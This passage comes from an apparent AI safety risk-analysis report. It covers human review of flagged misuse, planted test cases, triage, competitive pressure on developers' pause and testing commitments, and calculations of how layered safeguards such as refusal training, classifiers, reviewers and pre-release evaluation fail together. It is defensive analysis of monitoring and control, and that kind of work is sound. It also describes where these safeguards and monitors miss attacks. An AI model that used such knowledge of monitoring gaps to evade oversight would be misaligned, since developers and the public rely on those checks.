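Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted cases also help people find real targets. Participants searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and the target appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a target and feedback helped them find more targets in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two targets, detection rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Further tests suggested that planted cases work because they make targets seem more common, and feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

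The gain did not extend to different targets. When every planted case contained the same one of the two target letters, participants got no better at finding the other. A developer that plants only obvious requests for malware should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at recognising an attack spread over many sessions.

Planting cases could add a lot of work for reviewers. The extra trials in the first experiment raised the share of trials with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. To reach 25 per cent in the B3 queue, each reviewer would need about 32 planted cases a day on top of 101 real flags, almost a third more work. Ten a day would bring the share to about 10 per cent, but nobody has shown how much that increase would help.

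*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only one of seven remedies that increased detection, but they also led to more false alarms. In B3, a false alarm could mean suspending an innocent customer. Even if planted cases do little to improve detection, they are still worthwhile because they let a developer measure how many known cases its reviewers miss.

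### Workload limits and rotation

A cap on cases per reviewer protects the time spent on each case, but the excess flags go unread unless the developer decides in advance how to handle them. The developer could restrict only the accounts with the highest risk scores and bring in trained staff from other teams to read the rest. This would be better than restricting every flagged account until someone has reviewed it, because in the example more than 99 per cent of those accounts would belong to people who had done nothing seriously harmful.

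Mackworth's results support short breaks and feedback, but not reminders to stay alert. Rotating reviewers to other tasks is a reasonable extension, since it interrupts monitoring while they still do useful work. The best interval between breaks or rotations is unknown for reading conversations, so a developer could compare how many planted cases its reviewers miss early and late in a shift.

A recent scare does not reliably keep staff vigilant. Dissanayake's participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds, a briefing about last month's incident will do little to raise the vigilance of reviewers who have since read hundreds of harmless flags.

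### Clear decisions and the authority to act

The B3 equivalent of the tank operators' defined response to an alarm would be a procedure for reviewers that specifies which parts of an account's history to read, what evidence to look for and when to suspend the account.

*Looks Fine to Me* shows why the instructions need to be specific, because telling people to "review carefully" would not have helped those who were already checking the wrong things. Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but in 23 tasks their checks were generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. They produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 tasks, recognised the problem in 30 of those, and fixed it in 26.

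Vigilance also depends on what people are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Some of the plan rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but people seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one more command. Grouping all the flags on an account into a single case could bring the same benefit to B3, and would also shorten the queue.

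Suspending an account should take no more effort than clearing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A form that requires a page of justification for a suspension but one click for a clearance would discourage reviewers from suspending accounts that should be suspended.

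Better displays sometimes help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, half of whom saw only the AI's recommendations. The other half also saw how accurate the AI was in general and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The new display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A developer should judge a new review screen by how many planted cases reviewers catch, because reviewers' confidence may not reflect their accuracy.

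Training is at best a partial control against wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong advice from a model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered advice. The course may have reduced this effect without removing it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

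Finally, reviewers need the authority to act on what they find. Manton and colleagues list a "STOP culture", in which front-line staff are willing to halt production over a safety concern. A reviewer in B3 should be able to suspend an account without asking the sales team, and the customer should have a quick way to appeal. If managers punish every mistaken suspension, reviewers will demand stronger evidence before acting and miss more real cases. The head of the review team also needs to be able to restrict the model's riskiest uses or pause new sign-ups when the queue is longer than the team can read.

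### Automated triage

Automated triage can shorten the queue and raise the share of real cases in it. The best evidence that AI can help people detect something rare comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, AI assessed each mammogram and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

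Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but this difference could be due to chance.

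Counting cancers that appeared later, seven or eight in every 1,000 women had the disease, which is close to the nine in every 1,000 flags that are real in the B3 example. The result is therefore encouraging for B3, but it may not transfer. Malicious users adapt to avoid detection, which tumours do not do. The Swedish researchers could also count many of the missed cancers because they eventually caused symptoms, whereas a developer may never learn about an attack that it missed.

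A radiologist can also check a marked area of an image fairly easily, but it is harder to judge what somebody intends to do with a series of programming requests. An accurate model does not automatically make the person using it more accurate. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself, while physicians with access to it scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

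Triage could still make a large difference to the overloaded queue. Suppose that, after traffic doubles, a second automated check removes 90 per cent of the false flags and mistakenly removes 10 per cent of the real ones. The reviewers would then receive about 200 false flags and 16 real ones a day. Each reviewer would have about 22 flags to read, with more than 20 minutes per flag. The share of flags that are real would rise from 0.9 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. The reviewers would read 16 of the 18 real cases each day, compared with 9 at their old pace without triage.

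The drawback is the two lost cases. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code involved a similar trade-off. Adding a second stage cut the share of harmless actions the check blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of dangerous actions it let through from 6.6 to 17 per cent in a test on 52 real examples.

Reviewers cannot tell from individual cases whether triage is working. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that the later evaluation found it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. A developer should therefore have people read a random sample of the flags that triage removes. In the example, reading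 100 a day would uncover a wrongly removed case about every ten days.

A person who approves actions after an automated check may add less protection than a diagram suggests. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, or about 5 per cent. A team that draws such a person as a second barrier should therefore measure how often the person and the check miss the same commands, as it would for B1 and B2.

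## Competitive pressure on safety decisions

An overloaded review team, an outdated test and an unchecked fine-tuned model can all result from managers spending limited time and money on something else. Competition between AI developers makes this more likely. But "competition", like "racing" earlier, is too general an entry for a bow-tie diagram, so the analysis team has to break it down into the decisions it affects. Four of these decisions matter most in the running example.

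| Barrier | Escalation factor | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | Managers cut the evaluation short, because a rival's launch has brought the release date forward | Planned and actual days of testing |
| B2 | Staff loosen the classifier, because the product team has a target for fewer blocked requests | The classifier's miss rate before and after each change |
| B3 | Reviewers leave flags unread, because managers spent the staffing budget on growth | Flags per reviewer before and after each budget |
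| B4 | Executives relax the rule for withholding a release, because a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards | Every version of the rule, with the reason for each change |

Blocking fewer requests can be an improvement if the classifier blocks fewer harmless ones without missing more harmful ones. But if the product team's target is based only on the number of blocked requests, the team can also meet it by letting attackers through. The developer could require every change to keep the miss rate below a set limit.

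The two entries on B4 need different checks. If managers cut an evaluation short, an auditor can detect it by comparing what they did with the rule. But if executives change the rule first, that comparison will show no violation, so the auditor also has to compare the rule with its earlier versions.

### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how ordinary pressures can lead an organisation into an accident without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He pictured the organisation as a point moving within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can accept, or its operations are no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff avoid overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both tend to move the organisation closer to the safety boundary.

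People notice the cost and workload boundaries all the time, but they may not see the safety boundary until they cross it. Rasmussen thought several layers of protection could make this worse. When one barrier weakens, the others usually still hold, so nothing happens and the people who weakened it get no warning.

In the running example, the product team might loosen the classifier (B2) because it assumes reviewers will catch what the classifier misses. The managers who set the review budget might assume the classifier leaves little for reviewers to find. Each decision looks reasonable if the other barrier is sound. Similarly, the gauge and the switch at Buncefield each made the other seem less urgent.

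Rasmussen's main remedy was to make the safety boundary visible and teach people to work near it, because a campaign that only urges caution leaves the pressures in place. His model is qualitative, so developers cannot use it to measure how close they are to the boundary. However, it suggests that someone should review changes to all four barriers together, including changes that seemed too small to report.

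### Evidence of hurried testing

There is little public evidence of hurried testing, partly because a shortened test leaves few traces. Anthropic disclosed one small case in 2024, when it reported finishing its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline set by its first safety policy. It said the delay had improved the tests. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

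The next version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months. According to Anthropic, the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. This is a fair reason, since a rushed evaluation can miss a danger that a slower one would find. But Anthropic had also missed a safety deadline and then moved it. A longer interval lets models' abilities grow further between tests. Anthropic limited this problem by also requiring a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

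OpenAI faced criticism in April 2025 for compressing safety testing and releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer skipped any tests.

Testing can also fall behind model development without anyone cutting it short. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to help judge the biological risk from its models, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

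Developers could make this pressure easier to see by stating in each safety report how many days of testing they planned, how many they completed and which tests they dropped.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

OpenAI has written the behaviour of its rivals into its own release rules. Under the policy announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It sets itself four conditions:

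1. It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* argues that a rival's release could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. By this reasoning, if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards inconvenience OpenAI's honest customers but prevent few attacks.

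The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it looks, because it compares OpenAI's safeguards with the rival's rather than with the danger. If the rival has published its model's weights, for example, almost any safeguards would be more protective. Preventing a harmful relaxation would then depend on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. Its Safety Advisory Group gives a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide.

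A rival's weak safeguards could also affect a release even if OpenAI does not use the clause. When the advisory group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework does not require a public notice when this consideration decides an ordinary approval.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. A published rule with conditions is still better than a quiet change under pressure, and critics can hold OpenAI to the conditions. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

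OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 after it found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in the framework to pause at this threshold, and that it had never before paused any part of development over safety. A company can therefore keep a written safety commitment under commercial pressure, at least for a short pause. OpenAI said it would revise the framework, so an auditor should check whether the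 new version keeps the commitment.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

Anthropic has changed its rule more openly. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, it committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic's pause commitment always had an exception, which grew over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces this history. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0,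 in February 2026, dropped the commitment.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone cannot achieve what they could together. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

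Anthropic also gave practical reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had acted slowly. Later models might also need some safeguards that one company could not build alone. Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

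#### What Anthropic still promises

Three commitments in Appendix A of the current policy depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
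| All competitors with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not cover the case of a close competitor with weak safeguards, when the pressure to release would be strongest. For that case, Anthropic has promised that if it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is relatively small, its risk report will compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

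The commitments to delay also fit the running example poorly. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped the policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category. A model could be extremely good at hacking without crossing the threshold for automated research, in which case neither commitment to delay would apply.

Anthropic replaced the pause mainly with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

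The roadmap and the reports are escalation controls on a bow-tie diagram. The roadmap can improve safeguards and the reports can show that safeguards are inadequate, but neither stops a release. The old pause commitment was part of B4 itself, because it stated what the developer would do when an evaluation found a danger. A team that removes such a commitment should lower B4's rating for inherent strength, even if it adds better reports.

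Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause. None of the later versions restored the general commitment. According to Anthropic, version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current on 2 December. Anthropic does not appear to have invoked any of the commitments in Appendix A.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They became more positive after closer study, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. This is a reasonable view of the policy as a public document. In rating B4, however, a commitment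 that the developer would not have kept was never worth much, and removing it makes that weakness visible.

### Whether a lone pause could increase the total risk

Anthropic's argument against one developer pausing alone depends on what attackers do and how long the pause lasts. Suppose developers A and B are about to release models that would be equally useful to attackers, and 1,000 malicious users a year would divide evenly between them. B's safeguards stop 80 per cent of the malicious users who try its model. A's unfinished safeguards would stop 90 per cent, or 99 per cent after two more months of work. If A holds its model back, all its malicious users go to B.

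| A's decision | Users who get help from A in a year | Users who get help from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release the model | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Release now and never finish the safeguards | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Wait two months and release with finished safeguards | 4 | 117 | 121 |
| Release now and finish the safeguards within two months | 13 | 100 | 113 |

A permanent pause gives the worst result, as Anthropic's argument implies, but a two-month delay lets through only eight more malicious users than releasing at once and finishing the safeguards on time. If A releases at once and never finishes them, 37 more get through than if it finishes on time. Waiting is therefore safer if there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that A would abandon the work after release. Given the pressures that Rasmussen described, a chance that high is easy to imagine.

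The assumptions favour early release. If only half of A's malicious users switched to B, waiting would be as safe as releasing early, even if A was certain to finish on time. If A's model was much better at hacking than B's, the people it helped could also do more damage. This matters because the developers that most want to stay ahead tend to have the strongest models.

The calculation leaves out influence, which is central to Anthropic's case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one company spread to others. For example, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The evidence for this effect is mostly his own account, but 11 other companies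 adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have prompted action on the collective problem.

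Recent events suggest that AI companies can tolerate short delays. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. This is a reason to question any manager who claims that investors would never accept a delay, although one morning's trading cannot show that investors reward caution.

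### Controls inside the developer

#### Separate authority over releases

The people who can withhold a model should not also be responsible for meeting its sales targets. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully separates these roles. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on its advisory group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, need to approve the risk report only when a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

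Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain level of ability. This would be stronger, although board members also feel pressure when the company needs money. In the running example, the head of safety could have the power to stop a release. Only the board could overrule that decision, and it would have to give its reasons in writing so that an auditor could examine them.

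#### Minimum test periods

A minimum test period protects evaluators from a sudden change in the launch date by stopping managers from asking them to hurry. A deadline, by contrast, can make evaluators hurry, like the one Anthropic missed in 2024. The developer also needs a list of tests that evaluators must complete, since they could spend a month waiting for computing time and still meet the minimum.

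Any fixed testing period will sometimes be too long for a minor update. A developer could allow shorter tests for updates that barely change the model's abilities, provided that the evaluators decide which updates qualify. A product team under pressure to release quickly would probably classify too many updates as minor.

#### Public notice before a rule changes

Anthropic publishes its policy changes and keeps old versions available, often with the differences marked. Without this record, outsiders could not have traced how the exception to the pause commitment grew. But Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version by the day it takes effect, which may leave outsiders no time to object. A notice period of, for example, 30 days would give staff, customers and regulators a chance to respond before a change took effect.

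Staff can help enforce the rules if they can see the evidence. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete risk reports, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. These measures help when managers break a rule, but if the company weakens the rule itself, employees who object have no breach to report.

### Outside auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

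The accord had no deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same by 31 December. There are no penalties for missing that deadline. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

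The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards are due. Until the standards exist, an auditor may have to judge each company by its own rules, and a company that has relaxed its rules could do as well in an audit as one that has kept them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". That reading is fair for now, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules.

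Auditors also face competitive pressure. If a developer can choose and pay its auditor, it may prefer a lenient one, and a strict auditor may lose clients. Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assigning evaluators would be more useful than rating them, because with ratings alone, developers could still choose the most lenient evaluator with an acceptable score.

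Auditors also need to start work before release. A later audit can show that managers cut a test short, but attackers may already have used the model by then. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator could see the test schedule change and object before the launch. This would work as an escalation control on B4 only if the objection reached somebody who can stop the release.

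### Waiting periods and law

Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones, to slow the use of AI to build better AI. In the running example, this waiting period would be an escalation control on B4, because it would give evaluators more time before the next model arrived.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Reuters took the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. Amodei said that even a limited delay would keep a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

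Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it is improving itself. Then 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. Fourteen days is also about as long as METR had for its limited assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. The wait may be a useful trial of the procedure, but it gives evaluators little extra time.

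If every leading developer had to wait, each would lose less by waiting, because none would fall behind the others. The same is true of minimum test periods and audits. A law can bind these developers better than a voluntary agreement can, because a company cannot withdraw from a law when a rival gets ahead.

Existing laws only partly protect safety decisions from competitive pressure. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and publish summaries, safety frameworks and reports on each model. These laws make it harder to skip a safety report. Anthropic wants a federal law that would also require regular risk reports and independent evaluation, with authority to block risky models. According to *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training.

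Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability gives managers a financial reason to resist a rushed release. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability but doubts that it is enough. A court can award damages only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth.

American law also does not bind a foreign developer that releases its model's weights. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination with China on AI safety. Until there is an agreement, the developer in the running example should assume that some rivals will have weaker safeguards and decide in advance how to respond.

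### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks rules that serve its own interests. Leading developers can afford auditors, evaluators and long tests more easily than a new company can. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. If a law required similar monitoring from every developer, a small one might struggle to pay for it.

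The details of the companies' proposals give critics further reason for suspicion. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework sets out preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, in much more detail than it does the tests, danger thresholds and assessors. Such a law could free large developers from state rules before effective federal safeguards existed.

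The objection is weaker against a waiting period. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a smaller company that is catching up could carry on as before. The wait would reduce the leader's advantage.

Lawmakers can limit the burden of audits and tests by basing these duties on what a model can do instead of applying them to every AI company. A small developer with a weak model would then have very few duties, but one whose model could help somebody attack a hospital would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI, because the hospital would be in just as much danger.

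## Estimating how much weakened barriers raise the risk

Competitive pressure can weaken every barrier a little, while careless fine-tuning can ruin just one. A team with time to fix only one of these problems needs to know which adds more risk. A rough calculation can help, as long as the team remembers the assumptions behind it.

### Multiplying along a threat line

All the figures for the running example in this section are invented. Suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt on threat line 1 to get help with an attack. Trained-in refusal (B1) fails against 10 per cent of them, the classifier (B2) against 5 per cent and staff review (B3) against 20 per cent. If the barriers fail independently, the expected number of top events a year is:

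100 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1

That is one every ten years on average. The table shows what happens when the barriers weaken.

| State of the barriers | B1 | B2 | B3 | Expected top events a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| B1 badly weakened | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 39% |
| All three twice as likely to fail | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 55% |

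In the second row, B1 lets through half of the attempts, which somebody would probably notice. The changes in the third row are less noticeable, but because all three barriers become twice as likely to fail, the risk is eight times as high. If each barrier became only about 1.7 times as likely to fail, the risk would rise as much as it does in the second row.

Each probability has to cover an attacker's whole attempt, which may include many requests. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests. If an attacker sends 50 versions of a request, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed about 40 per cent of the time. The model's refusal rate per request therefore can't be compared directly with the figure for B1 in the table.

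The team calculates a separate total for threat line 2 and adds it to the first. Suppose a new model outgrows the safeguards once every two years, and pre-release evaluation (B4) misses this one time in five. If each miss leads to one top event, line 2 adds another 0.1 top events a year. If all four barriers became twice as likely to fail, line 1 would rise to 0.8 a year and line 2 only to 0.2. When all the barriers weaken together, risk rises by the largest factor on the line with the most barriers, which is also the line that looks best protected on the diagram.

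### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failure of one barrier doesn't make the next more likely to fail. Common-cause failures violate this condition. In his reliability engineering slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. Typical coupling factors are shared software, staff or procedures. In the running example, the root cause might be a new way of disguising harmful requests, and the coupling factor might be the training examples that B1 and B2 share.

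The beta-factor method is the most widely used way to put a number on this. Beta (β) is the fraction of a barrier's failures that come from a shared cause. For two barriers that each fail with probability p:

probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Two independent barriers that each fail with probability 0.1 fail together with probability 0.01. If a tenth of each barrier's failures are shared, the probability that both fail rises to about 0.018, which is 0.01 from shared failures plus 0.0081 from separate failures that happen to coincide.

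Shared causes matter more as barriers improve. Suppose the developer cuts both failure probabilities from 0.1 to 0.01. Joint failures would become 100 times rarer if the barriers were independent, but only about 17 times rarer if β stayed at 0.1. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated. By the beta-factor method, if 1 per cent of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten, they would fail together about once in a thousand cases.

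Engineers often choose β with a checklist. Rausand describes one from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Its roughly 40 questions cover topics such as physical separation, different technologies and different maintenance staff. The checklist gives a β of 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units that process their signals.

AI models seem to share many more of their mistakes than they would if they erred independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average model was wrong on about 325 items, so roughly 16 per cent of its errors were on items that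 every other model also got wrong.

Some of those items were ambiguous, and judging sentences is a different task from detecting attacks, so the 16 per cent figure cannot be used as β for B1 and B2. But ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap, because on items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models still provided only as much information as 2.7 independent models would.

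Buying the classifier from another company might not help much either. In Kohli's test, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different developers. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a substantial effect of sharing a developer, so a different supplier is still worth trying. That paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as B1 and B2 improve.

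#### Measuring joint failure directly

Rausand explains that the beta-factor method allows a shared cause to disable either one item or all of them. This limitation matters on threat line 1, where a new disguise might defeat B1 and B2 but not a reviewer who reads the account's history. The team can instead use the share of B1's misses that B2 also misses, which it measures when testing the two for independence. If that share were 30 per cent instead of 5, line 1 would produce 0.6 top events a year instead of 0.1.

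Measuring barriers in pairs is not enough to estimate how often they all fail together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, suppose three barriers each fail in 10 per cent of attempts, and every pair fails together in 2 per cent. All three could fail together in anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent of attempts. With 100 attempts a year, that would mean between zero and two top events a year on average.

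Agreement between the barriers doesn't show that they are correct, because they also agree when they all miss an attack. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity can sometimes reveal a shared error that isn't visible in their outputs. A developer without such a method needs to test all three barriers on the same set of attacks that it knows to be harmful.

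If B3 gets all its flags from B2, its failure probability on the attempts that B2 misses is 1 instead of 0.2, and line 1 produces 0.5 top events a year. This is as bad as the collapse of B1, although every barrier still has its original rating.

Without measurements of joint failure, the barriers' individual ratings allow a wide range of top-event rates. If the barriers fail independently, there are 0.1 top events a year. All three can't fail together more often than the strongest one fails, which is 5 per cent of the time, so the maximum is 5 a year. A diagram that shows only the individual ratings is consistent with both figures, which differ by a factor of 50.

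### Failures hidden between tests

Some failures disable a barrier and go unnoticed until somebody tests it. The switch on Tank 912 failed this way. In the running example, a software update might disconnect the classifier from part of the product without producing an error message.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the standard formula for such failures. Let λ be the failure rate per month and τ the number of months between tests. If the rate is constant and staff repair the barrier as soon as a test finds a fault, then:

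average failure probability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ λτ ≈ λτ ÷ 2

The approximation works because a hidden failure starts, on average, about halfway through the interval and lasts for the rest of it. It is accurate when λτ is small and too high otherwise. The table applies both versions to a classifier with a failure rate of 0.1 a month. The last column assumes the classifier also misses its usual 5 per cent of attempts while it is running.

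| Time between tests | Average probability that B2 is down | Approximation | Top events a year on line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 3 months | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 12 months | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.9 |

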